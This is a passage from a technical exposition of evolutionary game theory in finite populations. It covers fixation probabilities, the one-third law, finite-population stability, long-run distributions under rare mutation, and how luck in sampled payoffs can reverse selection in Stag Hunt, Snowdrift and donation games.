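| Large population first | s | 0 |

When s = 0.001, the exact probability that a mutant takes over a population of 100 is 0.0105, which agrees with 1/N + s/2. In a population of 100,000 it is 0.001, about twice what that formula gives. The formula's accuracy depends on the product Ns, which is 0.1 in the small population and 100 in the large one.

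For games, the corresponding product is βN, which also determines how closely a population follows the replicator equation. In the coordination game, a B mutant's chance of taking over a very large population is above the neutral benchmark as long as βN is below about 6.6. That means β must be below roughly 0.007 in a population of a thousand, and below roughly 0.000007 in a population of a million. For any fixed β, the mutant's chance falls below the benchmark once the population is large enough.

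Sample and Allen find that taking the large-population limit before the weak-selection limit gives a stricter condition for a mutant's fixation probability to exceed 1/N. Apart from ties, the mutant must earn more than the residents when rare (b > d) and must also satisfy a + b > c + d. No mutant in a coordination game meets the first requirement. They conclude that the one-third law appears to hold only when the weak-selection limit is taken first. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* states its assumption that βN goes to zero, which makes clear which populations its formulas cover. The one-third law also assumes a constant N, and *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no similar rule may hold when population size fluctuates.

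One comparison doesn't depend on the order. Under pairwise comparison, the chance of A replacing B divided by the chance of B replacing A is

ρ_A/ρ_B = exp(β(Δ(1) + … + Δ(N − 1)))

Changing β moves this ratio closer to 1 or further from it, but never across it. In the coordination game the ratio equals exp(−β(N + 3)), so a B mutant is always more likely to take over than an A mutant. For large N, A has the higher fixation probability if a + b > c + d, which in a coordination game means that A is risk-dominant. Sample and Allen prove that, for the Moran process, this condition is the same whichever limit is taken first.

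This robustness doesn't extend far beyond games with two players and two strategies. Wu and colleagues ranked strategies by how common they are in the long run when mutations are rare, and checked whether the ranking at weak selection stayed the same as β increased. With two strategies and three players, the ranking could change, depending on the copying rule. In randomly generated two-player games, the ranking changed at least once in over a quarter of games with three strategies, more than half with four, and nearly all with eight. A later paper with the same title, *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, sets β = c/N, where c is now a constant rather than a payoff, and lets N grow. Small and large values of c then give results much like those from the two orders of limits.

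### Random groups in an infinite population

A different model, from *Local Replicator Dynamics* (Hilbe, 2011), leads to the one-third law without using fixation probabilities. In this model, an infinite population repeatedly splits into random groups of N. Everyone plays everyone else in their group, then one member compares payoffs with a random fellow member and may copy that member's strategy. New random groups then form. Chance affects each group but averages out over infinitely many groups.

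The result is an ordinary replicator equation with different payoffs. If a player of strategy i earns p against strategy j, and the opponent earns q from the same encounter, Hilbe's equation replaces p with

p − (p + q)/N

The correction arises because players compare themselves only with others in their own group. A player's own payoff and its opponents' payoffs both raise the group average that the player has to beat. A strategy can therefore spread either by earning more or by making others earn less, which biologists call *spite*. Spite matters in small groups, but its effect vanishes as N grows.

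For groups of ten, the coordination game's payoffs (6, 0, 5, 3) become (4.8, −0.5, 4.5, 2.4), and the share of B-players needed for B to spread drops from 25% to 9%. Hilbe proves that, with thresholds corrected this way, the one-third law is exact for every N under weak selection. That is, a mutant in a coordination game is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a Moran population of size N exactly when its threshold in the corrected game is below one third. So the same corrected payoffs describe both a finite population where everybody plays everybody and an infinite one where people play and copy in small groups.

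Selection can favor spite over cooperation even in a Harmony game, where cooperating earns more against either opponent. In Hilbe's example, a cooperator gets 10 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a defector gets 9 and 0. But in a group of three cooperators and one defector, the defector averages 9 and the cooperators average (10 + 10 + 1)/3 = 7, so a cooperator who copies the most successful member will defect. Under the Moran process with N = 4 and β = 0.1, a lone defector has a 30% chance of taking over and a lone cooperator has a 19% chance, compared with 25% for a neutral mutant. (Hilbe's weak-selection approximation gives 36% and 19%.) Hilbe expects people playing this game in a laboratory to cooperate anyway, because they would work out the consequences of copying the defector.

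### Stability in a finite population

Since mutants that cannot invade may still take over more often than neutral ones, Nowak and colleagues proposed a stricter version of the evolutionarily stable strategy for finite populations, called ESS_N. Strategy B has this property against A if

1. a single A mutant has lower fitness than the B-players around it, which means b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2);
2. the A mutant's fixation probability is below 1/N.

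Under weak selection, a strategy meets the second requirement when the exact finite-N condition holds with its inequality reversed. For N = 2, both requirements reduce to b < c. For large N, they become b < d and, in a coordination game, x* > 1/3. A strategy can therefore be stable in the infinite model without being an ESS_N, and in small populations a strategy can be an ESS_N without being stable in the infinite model. In one coordination game that Nowak and colleagues describe, only B is an ESS_N when N is 12 or less, both A and B are ESS_N when N is between 13 and 52, and only A is an ESS_N when N is 53 or more.

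In the coordination game above, under weak selection, the inefficient strategy B is an ESS_N at every population size and the efficient strategy A is never an ESS_N. With β = 0.1, A becomes an ESS_N when the population exceeds about 80. Whether a strategy is an ESS_N therefore depends on selection strength and N as well as payoffs, whereas the original ESS condition depends only on payoffs.

Taylor and colleagues classify all the possibilities for two strategies. For each strategy they ask whether a single mutant has higher fitness than the residents ("can invade") and whether its fixation probability exceeds 1/N. The answers could combine in sixteen ways, but eight are impossible. For example, if both fixation probabilities are below 1/N, neither mutant can invade. The other eight are these:

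| Can A invade? | Can B invade? | Fixation probability above 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | A only |
| no | yes | B only |
| yes | yes | A only, both, or B only |
| no | no | A only, neither, or B only |

A payoff matrix falls in only one of the four rows in the infinite model, but in a finite population it can move from row to row as N grows. Taylor and colleagues give an example with a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3 and d = 1, where A earns more than B at every share in an infinite population. With fitness equal to payoff, B is favored in both invasion and replacement up to N = 21, and A is favored in both only from N = 102. In between, neither is favored to invade, and the type more likely to replace the other shifts gradually from B to A. This again happens because B earns much more against A than A earns against B.

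Such differences, measured relative to the benchmark, can persist even in very large populations. Suppose every player, whether using A or B, earns 3 against A and 1 against B. In the infinite model, A and B are equally fit. For a population of size N, Taylor and colleagues calculate fixation probabilities of exactly 1/(2N) for A and 3/(2N) for B. Both approach zero as N grows, but B is three times as likely as A to take over at every N.

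### When infinite-population stability misleads at any size

*On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (Molina and Earn, 2021) shows that when mutations can be arbitrarily small, some games have no population size beyond which the infinite model correctly identifies stable strategies. The paper studies a Snowdrift game in which groups of n players, drawn at random from the population, contribute any amount to a shared project. Each player receives a benefit that depends on the group's total contribution and incurs a cost that depends on their own contribution.

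Biologists usually call a contribution stable in such a model if rare mutants who contribute slightly more or slightly less do worse. This requires that marginal benefit and marginal cost balance and that K_b < K_c, where K_b and K_c are the second derivatives, or curvatures, of the benefit and the cost. If K_b is positive, each additional unit contributed adds more benefit than the last.

Molina and Earn prove that for every population size, some games of this kind have a contribution that mutants with slightly different contributions cannot invade but can replace with a higher probability than a neutral mutant would. In their construction, benefits accelerate, and a lone mutant does slightly worse than the residents, but two or more mutants do better. They confirmed the prediction in an example with groups of five in a population of 200, running ten million simulations for each mutant they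 tried.

A sufficient condition for this to happen is

K_b < K_c(N − 1)/(N − n) < K_b[1 + 2(n − 1)/N]

with K_b positive. That leaves less and less room as N grows, which might make the problem look like a curiosity. But their proof uses a cautious bound, and the weights behind the one-third law give a wider range. For very small mutations under pairwise comparison, what matters is again the payoff difference with (N + 1)/3 mutants present. This replaces 2(n − 1)/N with 2(n − 1)/3, which doesn't shrink. In a large population with groups of five, the problem arises whenever K_c is between 1 and about 3.7 times K_b.

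Molina and Earn also fix the game and let N grow. If K_c is greater than (2n − 1)K_b, the stable contribution in a large enough finite population resists both invasion and replacement by slightly different mutants. This is true for any updating rule under which the strategy with higher average fitness is expected to increase, because mutants do worse than residents even when only one resident is left. The condition always holds when benefits level off and costs accelerate, which is a common assumption in biology, so in such cases the infinite model can safely be used to judge whether a strategy resists these mutants.

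If K_c lies between K_b and (2n − 1)K_b, some updating rules favour replacement by very small mutations and others oppose it, at every large population size. An infinite-population model has no updating rule, so it cannot predict whether replacement is favoured.

These results are consistent with the exponential decline of ρ, because they apply in the limit where the size of the mutation goes to zero while N stays fixed. Near the stable contribution, payoff differences are proportional to the square of the mutation's size, so a small enough mutation is always under weak selection. Under pairwise comparison, a mutation of fixed size still has a chance of replacing a contribution with K_b < K_c that goes to zero exponentially as N grows.

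## What do very small takeover probabilities decide in the long run?

In the coordination game from the last section, with β = 0.1, a lone A-player among 99 B-players takes over about once in 3.4 million attempts, and a lone B-player among 99 A-players about once in 116. Both are less likely to take over than a neutral mutant. But if mutation never stops, mutants of each type eventually succeed, and the population plays B nearly all of the time because B-mutants take over far more often.

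### One state per strategy

Suppose that at each update, with probability μ, the individual chosen to revise switches to the other strategy instead of comparing payoffs. On average Nμ mutants then appear per generation. If μ is small enough, the population is nearly always all A or all B, and it moves between these pure states with the following probabilities per update:

all B → all A: μρ_A

all A → all B: μρ_B

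Over a long period the population must switch equally often in both directions. If it spends a share p of its time in all A, then pμρ_B = (1 − p)μρ_A, and so

p = ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B)

The mutation rate cancels. However small the two fixation probabilities are, only their ratio affects p.

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that this shortcut works for any number of strategies. The probability of moving from "all play i" to "all play j" is the probability that an i-player mutates to j, times the probability that a single j-player takes over a population of i-players. Their proof tracks the population only when all its members play the same strategy. As μ goes to zero, a second mutation during a takeover becomes so unlikely that these products alone determine the long-run shares.

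With ten strategies and a hundred individuals, the reduced chain has ten states instead of over four trillion. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (2024) describes the same limit by measuring time in units of one over the mutation rate. On that scale, takeovers are instantaneous and the population jumps between pure states.

The theorem applies only if the chain has a single long-run distribution. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) extended it to some processes in which the population never returns to certain states. The theorem doesn't cover models in which no single mutant can ever take over, such as the one by Kandori, Mailath and Rob.

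### The ratio of the two probabilities

Under pairwise comparison, ρ_A/ρ_B is the exponential of β times the sum of the payoff differences Δ(1) to Δ(N − 1). Each additional A-player changes Δ by the same amount, so the sum is N − 1 times the average of the first and last terms, which are

Δ(1) = b − [c + (N − 2)d]/(N − 1)

Δ(N − 1) = [(N − 2)a + b]/(N − 1) − c

Adding these and multiplying by (N − 1)/2 gives

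ρ_A/ρ_B = exp{β[N(a + b − c − d)/2 − a + d]}

For the coordination game (a = 6, b = 0, c = 5, d = 3) with N = 100, the square bracket is −100 − 6 + 3 = −103. With β = 0.1, the ratio is exp(−10.3), or about 1 in 29,700. Dividing the fixation probability of A (1 in 3.44 million) by that of B (0.865%) gives the same ratio. The population therefore spends 99.997% of its time with everyone playing B and earning 3, although everyone would earn 6 if they all played A.

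Both states are stable under the replicator equation, which doesn't rank them. In the finite population, the term containing N dominates the exponent as N grows, so the population spends almost all of its time in one state unless a + b = c + d. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) uses the same reasoning to prove that, in some systems with two or three strategies, the long-run cooperation rate tends to 0 or 1 as the population grows.

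The Stag Hunt from the first section is an exception because a + b and c + d both equal 7, which makes the exponent −4β at every population size. With β = 1, the population spends 1.8% of its time cooperating, whether it has ten members or a million. The −4 comes from the two-individual shift in the cooperation threshold, which is a negligible share of a large population but has the same effect on the long-run odds at every population size.

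If A-players and B-players mutate at different rates, the odds of all A against all B are ρ_A/ρ_B multiplied by the ratio of the B-players' mutation rate to the A-players'. For the two states to be equally common in the coordination game, B-players would have to mutate 3.7 times as often as A-players when N = 10, and nearly 30,000 times as often when N = 100.

### When the updating rule changes the winner

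Under pairwise comparison, the risk-dominant strategy wins any coordination game once the population is large. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, found that this isn't generally true of the Moran process when fitness equals payoff. There the relative chance of a step up or down depends on the ratio of the payoffs instead of their difference, so the logarithms of the payoffs add up. For large N, A dominates the long run if

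∫ ln[b + (a − b)x] dx > ∫ ln[d + (c − d)x] dx

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

A drop in payoff lowers its logarithm more than an equal rise increases it, so a strategy whose payoff varies more with the state of the population is at a disadvantage. In the Stag Hunt, cooperators earn between 1 and 6 and defectors between 2 and 5. The averages are equal, but the defectors' payoffs vary less. With N = 100 and β = 1, a Moran population cooperates only about 1/4,000 of the time, and this share shrinks exponentially with N.

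Fudenberg and colleagues give a more extreme example with a = 16, b = 8, c = 1 and d = 24. Strategy B is both efficient and risk-dominant, yet the Moran process selects A in large populations. A lone B-player earns 15 less than the residents and a lone A-player earns 16 less, but the lone B-player has only a sixteenth of the residents' fitness, while the lone A-player has a third. Pairwise comparison selects B in the same game once the population exceeds 16.

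The last section's result that risk dominance decides the comparison, whichever limit comes first, applies to weak selection, so it is consistent with this one. In this game, a large Moran population spends most of its time in B when β is below about 0.036 and in A when β is above that value. Predicting the long run under stronger selection therefore requires knowing how individuals update their strategies.

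### Three strategies

Fudenberg and Imhof analyze a game in which all three strategies are stable in the replicator equation. Everyone earns 1 if all play strategy 1, 2.5 if all play strategy 2, and 4 if all play strategy 3. But when strategies 1 and 3 meet, strategy 1 earns 2 and strategy 3 earns only 0.1. The table gives the long-run shares of the three pure states under the Moran process.

| Mutation rates | N = 10 (strategies 1, 2, 3) | N = 50 (strategies 1, 2, 3) |
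|---|---|---|
| Equal | 72%, 6%, 22% | 8%, 0%, 92% |
| Strategy 2 mutates a hundredth as often | 10%, 87%, 3% | 8%, 0.4%, 91% |

With equal mutation rates, the population of ten spends most of its time in the worst state and the population of fifty in the best. The harm that strategy 1 does to its opponents matters a great deal in the smaller population, while a strategy's payoff against itself matters more in the larger one. If strategy 2 rarely mutates, the prediction changes completely for the smaller population and hardly at all for the larger one.

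The strategy that attracts the largest share of starting points under the replicator equation also may not be the one a finite population plays most in the long run. Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with three languages. Speakers of language 1 earn 10 with each other and 1 with anyone else, while speakers of languages 2 and 3 earn between 7 and 9 when they meet speakers of either of those two languages. Under the replicator equation, 31% of starting points lead to language 1, the smallest share of the three. Yet a large Moran population with rare mutation speaks language 1 nearly all of the time. When all three languages are common, speakers of 2 and 3 benefit from understanding each other. But when mutation is rare, only two languages are present during a takeover, and language 1 is very hard for a single other language to displace.

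### How long does the population have to wait?

These shares are averages over an indefinitely long time. To see how much time must pass before they apply, suppose that one mutant appears every hundred generations, whatever the population size. The table shows the average time before the coordination game's population leaves each pure state, under pairwise comparison with β = 0.1.

| N | Share of time in all A | Generations before all A gives way to B | Generations before all B gives way to A |
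|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 740 | 2,700 |
| 20 | 9% | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4,000 | 800,000 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 11,600 | 340 million |
| 200 | 1 in 650 million | 60,000 | 39 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 4 × 10⁴³ | 3 billion | 10⁵³ |

Both waits grow exponentially, roughly as exp(βN/8) for the switch from all A to all B and exp(9βN/8) for the reverse. The population doesn't need to make the slower switch to reach the predicted long-run state, because if it starts in all B it is already there, and if it starts in all A it only has to switch once. Any gap between the probability of finding the population in all A and its long-run value shrinks as exp(−Nμ(ρ_A + ρ_B)t) after t generations, so the rate depends mainly on the larger fixation probability.

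If a hundred people each revise their strategy once a day, 11,600 generations take 32 years. For a thousand people, the corresponding wait is eight million years, and the payoffs would surely change before then. So in this game the long-run prediction is both clear-cut and reached in a realistic time only when βN is between about 5 and 20. At lower values the population still spends a good part of its time in A, and at much higher values the starting state matters more than the long-run distribution.

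For other games there may be no such range. If the payoff difference has the same slope but the threshold is at 51% instead of 75%, the long-run odds reach 100 to 1 only when βN is about 115. By then, the favoured strategy needs on the order of 10²⁴ mutants or more before one takes over. Long-run theory still predicts which strategy is favoured in such a game, but no real population would last long enough for anyone to observe the result.

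With N = 100, a successful takeover lasts about 85 generations on average, a tiny fraction of the wait before it. Antal and Scheuring proved that the average duration is the same in both directions, even though one takeover is nearly 30,000 times as likely as the other. The wait to leave all A averages 11,600 generations but varies widely, and about one population in ten leaves within 1,200.

Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, studied how long a population with mutation takes to approach its long-run distribution. They defined the mixing time as the time until the distance between the current and long-run distributions falls below a set value, such as a quarter. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. In a symmetric coordination game, mixing times grew exponentially with N for populations starting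 near a pure state. Stronger selection pushes a mixed population to one end faster, so without mutation the population reaches a single strategy sooner. With mutation, stronger selection lengthened the mixing time because it also holds the population near that end.

This slowness can also make simulation results misleading. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) notes that numerical results can depend on the starting state even though the true long-run distribution does not. Agreement between runs from the same starting state is therefore weak evidence that a simulation has reached that distribution.

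### How rare must mutation be?

The reduced chain requires each mutant's lineage to take over or die out before the next mutant appears. In *How small are small mutation rates?*, Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012) compared the chain's predictions with the exact long-run distribution, using the same measure of distance as Black and colleagues. They found that, for every two-strategy game except coexistence games such as Snowdrift, the error stays below a chosen tolerance if the mutation rate μ is below that tolerance divided by a quantity of order N ln N.

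This means that mutants should appear much less often than once every ln N generations, which is on the order of the time a successful mutant needs to take over when selection is not weak. In the coordination game with N = 100 and β = 0.1, one mutant every hundred generations is rare enough that both strategies are present only about 3% of the time. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* uses a stricter rule of thumb, μ < 1/N², or less than one mutant every N generations. This leaves time for a neutral mutant to take over, which takes about N generations under the Moran process.

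Genetic mutation often meets these conditions. According to *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015), the mutation rate μ at a single site in the human genome is about 10⁻⁸ per generation. At that rate, Nμ ln N is about 0.001 for ten thousand individuals and 0.14 for a million, so the approximation becomes doubtful at some population size above a million. Cultural experimentation is much more frequent. If people try a random strategy in 1% of their revisions, Nμ ln N exceeds 1 in a group of about thirty.

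Lowering the mutation rate makes the reduced chain more accurate, but it lengthens the waits by the same factor as the rate falls. In the coordination game with N = 100, one mutant every ten thousand generations would keep the population very close to a pure state nearly all the time. It would also raise the average wait in all A from 11,600 generations to over a million.

### Why coexistence games are different

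In Snowdrift with N = 100 and β = 1, mutants that establish themselves coexist with the residents for about ten million generations, and any mutants that appear in the meantime make little difference. For the population to spend 95% of its time in a pure state, mutants must appear no more than about once in 120 million generations. In the coordination game with the same N and β, once in 21 generations is rare enough.

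Wu and colleagues show that in coexistence games the mutation rate has to fall at least as fast as exp(−N)/√N. They treat β and the payoffs as constants of order one, which hides the actual exponent. Their calculation gives

βN(b − d)² / [2(b − d + c − a)]

which for Snowdrift is βN/6, the same exponent that governs how long coexistence lasts without mutation. It makes small populations much less demanding: with twenty individuals and β = 1, one mutant every 580 generations is rare enough. And if selection is so weak that βN stays near 1, the ordinary N ln N bound applies to coexistence games too.

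In the reduced chain for Snowdrift with N = 100 and β = 1, the odds of all-cooperate against all-defect are exp(−53). These odds are correct in the limit as μ goes to zero, but they are of little use for describing a population with any measurable mutation rate. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the concentration on pure states results from taking this limit. At a fixed small mutation rate, they expect a large population to spend its time near the mixture. Black and colleagues found that stronger selection shortens mixing times in a coexistence game, because selection pulls the population towards the mixture from both sides. The population then reaches its long-run distribution quickly, but that distribution differs from the one the reduced chain gives.

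Modellers still use the chain widely. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), for example, says that the approximation remains valid well beyond the limit of vanishing mutation. The N ln N bound supports that claim for coordination games and games with a dominant strategy. But for a hundred Snowdrift players with one mutant every hundred generations, the approximation would predict almost universal defection, even though about a third of the players cooperate.

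## How can a worse strategy win by luck when each player plays few games?

In all the calculations so far, individuals earned their expected payoffs because they played everybody else. Suppose instead that the population is infinite and each individual plays only m matches, each with a new random partner, before anyone revises a strategy. A learner then compares its average payoff per match with that of a random role model. The strategies' shares still change smoothly, but each decision to copy depends on two small samples, which can change the direction the shares move.

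### A Stag Hunt with one match each

Take a Stag Hunt in which a stag hunter earns 6 with another stag hunter and 0 with a hare hunter, while a hare hunter earns 3 with a stag hunter and 1 with another hare hunter. If 40% of the population hunts stag, the expected payoffs are

stag: 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.4

hare: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8

Stag hunting has the higher expected payoff whenever more than a quarter of the population does it, so the replicator equation predicts that it will spread from 40% to everyone.

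After one match, however, a stag hunter has either 6 or 0, and a hare hunter has either 3 or 1. A stag hunter who met another stag hunter has earned more than any hare hunter, and one who met a hare hunter has earned less than any hare hunter. The second case is more common, so the hare hunter wins 60% of comparisons between the two. With more matches, the better strategy wins more often:

| Matches each, m | Stag hunter earned more | Tie | Hare hunter earned more |
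|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| 10 | 69% | 7% | 24% |
| 100 | 97% | under 1% | 2% |

A second match is enough to put stag hunters ahead in most comparisons, because one good partner out of two gives them an average of 3, which a hare hunter can at best equal. Further matches reduce the effect of luck slowly, because the stag hunters' average lead is 0.6 for any m, while the standard deviation of the difference between two players is about 3.1/√m. It takes about 150 matches each to bring the hare hunters' share of wins below 1%. If only 30% of the population hunts stag, the average lead is 0.2 and reaching that threshold takes about 1,100 matches each.

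### How often a strategy wins and by how much

These are the four possible comparisons between a stag hunter and a hare hunter after one match each:

| Stag hunter's payoff | Hare hunter's payoff | Probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 16% | +3 |
| 6 | 1 | 24% | +5 |
| 0 | 3 | 24% | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | −1 |

Stag hunters win less often than hare hunters, but they win by 4.2 on average, compared with 1.8 for hare hunters. Whether stag hunting spreads therefore depends on how strongly learners respond to the size of the payoff difference.

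The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* lists a simple rule called "Imitate if Better", under which a player always copies whoever earned more, however small the difference. Hare hunting spreads under this rule because it earns more 60% of the time.

At the other extreme, the chance of copying can be proportional to the payoff difference. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) considers learners who never copy anyone who earned less, and who copy a more successful role model with probability equal to the payoff difference divided by the largest possible difference, which is 5 here. When the learner and the role model hunt different prey, a hare hunter switches with probability (0.16 × 3 + 0.24 × 5)/5 = 33.6%, and a stag hunter switches with probability (0.24 × 3 + 0.36 × 1)/5 = 21.6%. The gap of 12 percentage points is the difference in expected payoffs, 0.6,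 divided by 5.

In any game, if the probability of copying is linear in the payoff difference, its average over all lucky and unlucky results equals the probability at the average payoff difference. Fontanari shows that an infinite population then follows the replicator equation, up to a constant factor in speed, even if each payoff comes from a single game. This is no longer true with a nonlinear rule.

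Pairwise comparison uses a nonlinear rule. Let D be the stag hunter's realized payoff per match minus the hare hunter's. The share of stag hunters, x, then changes according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) · E[tanh(βD/2)]

where E stands for the average over all possible results. With expected payoffs, the last factor would be tanh(β × 0.6/2), which is always positive. With one match each and 40% stag hunters, it is

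0.24 tanh(2.5β) − 0.08 tanh(1.5β) − 0.36 tanh(0.5β)

Because tanh levels off at 1, a learner with large β responds almost the same way to a payoff difference of 5 as to a difference of 3. With β = 1, a hare hunter has a 0.99 probability of copying a stag hunter who is 5 ahead and a 0.95 probability of copying one who is 3 ahead. Stag hunting's large wins therefore lose most of their effect on copying, while hare hunting's frequent small wins keep much of theirs. The direction of change reverses at β = 0.99.

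| Selection strength β | Change per generation from 40% stag hunters, expected payoffs | Same, after one match each | Share above which stag hunting spreads, after one match each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.7 points | +0.7 points | 25.4% |
| 0.5 | +3.6 | +1.6 | 32% |
| 1 | +7.0 | −0.05 | 40.2% |
| 2 | +12.9 | −2.7 | 47% |
| infinite | +24 | −4.8 | 50% |

When learners compare expected payoffs, the threshold is 25% whatever the strength of selection, β. When they compare realized payoffs, the threshold rises with β, so a population that starts with 40% stag hunters ends up hunting stag if β is 0.5 but hare if β is 2. Playing more matches brings the threshold back down. Even when learners always copy whoever did better, the threshold falls from 50% with one match to 31% with two and 26% with ten.

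### How weak does selection have to be?

As Traulsen and Hauert note, the copying probability in pairwise comparison becomes linear in the payoff difference when β is close to zero. Keeping the next term as well gives

E[tanh(βD/2)] ≈ (β/2) · {E[D] − β²E[D³]/12}

The first term depends only on expected payoffs, so under weak selection the strategy with the higher expected payoff spreads, unless the two are exactly tied. The second term determines how weak selection must be for this to hold. In the example, E[D] is only 0.6, but E[D³] is about 27 because cubing gives great weight to the occasional difference of 5. With β = 0.1, luck slows the spread of stag hunting by about 4%.

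The approximation is therefore safe only if β is small compared with one divided by the payoff differences that individual players see. A small product of β and the difference in expected payoffs is not enough. At β = 1 that product is a moderate 0.6, but learners compare payoffs that differ by up to 5. When a game has large prizes and nearly equal average payoffs, selection must be very weak, or each player must play many matches, before expected payoffs can safely replace realized ones.

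In *Stochastic sampling of interaction partners versus deterministic payoff assignment*, Woelfing and Traulsen (2009) proved that in finite populations, evolution under weak selection is the same whether each payoff comes from a single interaction or from playing the whole population. Under strong selection, the fixation probabilities differ.

The Stag Hunt shows how large this difference can be. Suppose that learners always copy whoever earned more, and that each of the two players being compared has played one match with a random other member of the population. A lone stag hunter always earns 0, so no one copies it. A lone hare hunter earns 3, less than most of the stag hunters, but a stag hunter that happened to meet it earned 0 and will copy it. The fixation formula gives the lone hare hunter a probability of exactly 1/2^(N−2) of taking over a population of size N, or 1 in 256 in a population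 of ten. If learners compared expected payoffs instead, that probability would be zero, because the stag hunters in a population of ten would average 5.33 against the hare hunter's 3.

Single matches also reverse the long-run prediction. When players receive their expected payoffs, selection favours stag hunting over hare hunting at every β in populations of more than five, because stag hunting is risk-dominant as well as efficient. But when each player's payoff comes from a single match and mutation is rare, a population of any given size spends nearly all its time hunting hare if selection is strong enough.

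### Games in which luck cannot reverse the direction

In a donation game, a cooperator gives up c to give its partner a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing. A defector's payoff is whatever its partner gives it, and a cooperator's payoff is whatever its partner gives it minus c. Both are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so luck is as likely to favour one as the other, but the cooperator always loses c.

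For example, let b = 3 and c = 1, with 40% cooperators. After one match each, a cooperator has earned more than a defector only if the cooperator met a cooperator and the defector met a defector, which happens in 24% of comparisons. With β = 1, defection spreads at 63% of the speed predicted from expected payoffs. If learners always copy the more successful player, it spreads at about half the predicted speed. But defection never becomes less common, however few matches people play.

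The same is true whenever one strategy earns more against every possible partner. If two cooperators have each played m matches, either is equally likely to be ahead by any given margin, so neither has an advantage on average. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, replacing one of them with a defector who meets the same partners raises that player's payoff in every case, so the comparison always shifts towards defection. In a Harmony game, the same argument favours cooperation. The argument requires that both players have the same number of matches and that a larger payoff lead always makes copying more likely. It doesn't cover reproduction in proportion to payoffs when only a few pairs in the whole population have played.

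Luck can change the direction of selection only in games where the better strategy depends on what the partner plays. In the Snowdrift game with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, a cooperator earns 3 or 1 and a defector earns 5 or 0. Based on expected payoffs, the stable mixture is one third cooperators. If players play only one match each before learning, that share rises to 43% when β = 1 and to 50% when learners always copy whoever earned more. Luck helps cooperation here because defectors rely on large but infrequent wins.

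In that Snowdrift game and in the Stag Hunt above, one strategy has both the highest and the lowest of the four payoffs. When β is infinite and everyone plays one match, only this ranking matters, and the resting point is always one half. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 6, 1, 5 and 2, expected payoffs already put the threshold at one half, and luck does not move it at any β.

### Unequal numbers of matches

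In practice some people also play more matches than others. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, studied finite populations in which each individual has a random number of interactions. They found that the resulting noise in payoffs reduces the intensity of selection. They call this a rise in temperature because in physics, particles at a higher temperature respond less to differences in energy. In pairwise comparison, temperature is 1/β.

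Luck has roughly the same effect as weaker selection when it is roughly symmetric, as it is in the donation game or after many matches, but not when one strategy wins rarely but by a lot. The Stag Hunt is an example, even when everyone plays the same number of matches. Suppose 40% of players hunt stag and the selection strength β is 1. With a hundred matches each, stag hunting spreads as fast as it would with expected payoffs and β = 0.98. The equivalent β is 0.83 with ten matches and 0.5 with two. With one match, stag hunting declines, and there is no equivalent because lowering β can slow its spread but can't reverse it.

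Random variation in the number of matches matters more if players compare total payoffs instead of averages. In Nowak's simulations, each individual picks m partners, and the copying rule divides the difference in totals by 2m, the average number of matches. With m = 1, two players in a large population have the same number of matches only 31% of the time. If everybody earns about 10 per match, the player with more matches will usually have the higher total, whatever strategies the two use. Adding the same amount to every payoff, which has no effect in the replicator equation, therefore weakens selection in this model.

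Nowak nevertheless found that raising m from 1 to 100 made no discernible difference to the long-run average payoff in his simulations of repeated games. In the same simulations, a broad range of selection strengths led to nearly the highest possible payoff, so if luck mainly weakens selection, the weaker selection probably still led to nearly that payoff. m could still matter in one-shot games, where each match gives a single payoff instead of an average over many rounds, or when players learn only from the last round of a repeated game.

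### Luck in a population arranged in a ring

The guarantee for the donation game assumes a well-mixed population. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, found that luck can reverse the prediction when ten individuals are arranged in a ring. Each cooperator pays 1 to produce a benefit of 4. It gives 2 to each neighbour in one version and all 4 to a randomly chosen neighbour in the other, so each neighbour receives 2 on average in both versions. A random individual then dies, and its two neighbours compete to fill the gap, each with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff).

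When cooperators split the benefit, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector at every selection strength examined. When cooperators give to one neighbour at random, this is true only under weak selection, and beyond a certain strength a lone defector is more likely to take over.

Two defectors side by side can spread only if a cooperator next to them dies and a defector wins the empty place. If cooperators split their benefits between neighbours, the defector next to the empty place has a payoff of 2, from the cooperator who died, while the competing cooperator on the other side has 4 − 1 = 3. As selection gets stronger, the defector's chance of winning goes to zero. But if each cooperator gives its whole benefit to one neighbour, half the time the cooperator who died gave all 4 to the defector. The competing cooperator then has at most 3, so strong selection makes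 the defector win.

Under weak selection, the two versions behave identically in any population structure. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, 2019) derives a general condition for when weak selection favours those who produce benefits for their neighbours, and this condition also applies to random payoffs. Simulations or formulas based on average benefits therefore reliably show whether selection favours producers when β is close to zero, but the ring example shows that they can be wrong when β is larger.

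### What if the competitors play each other?

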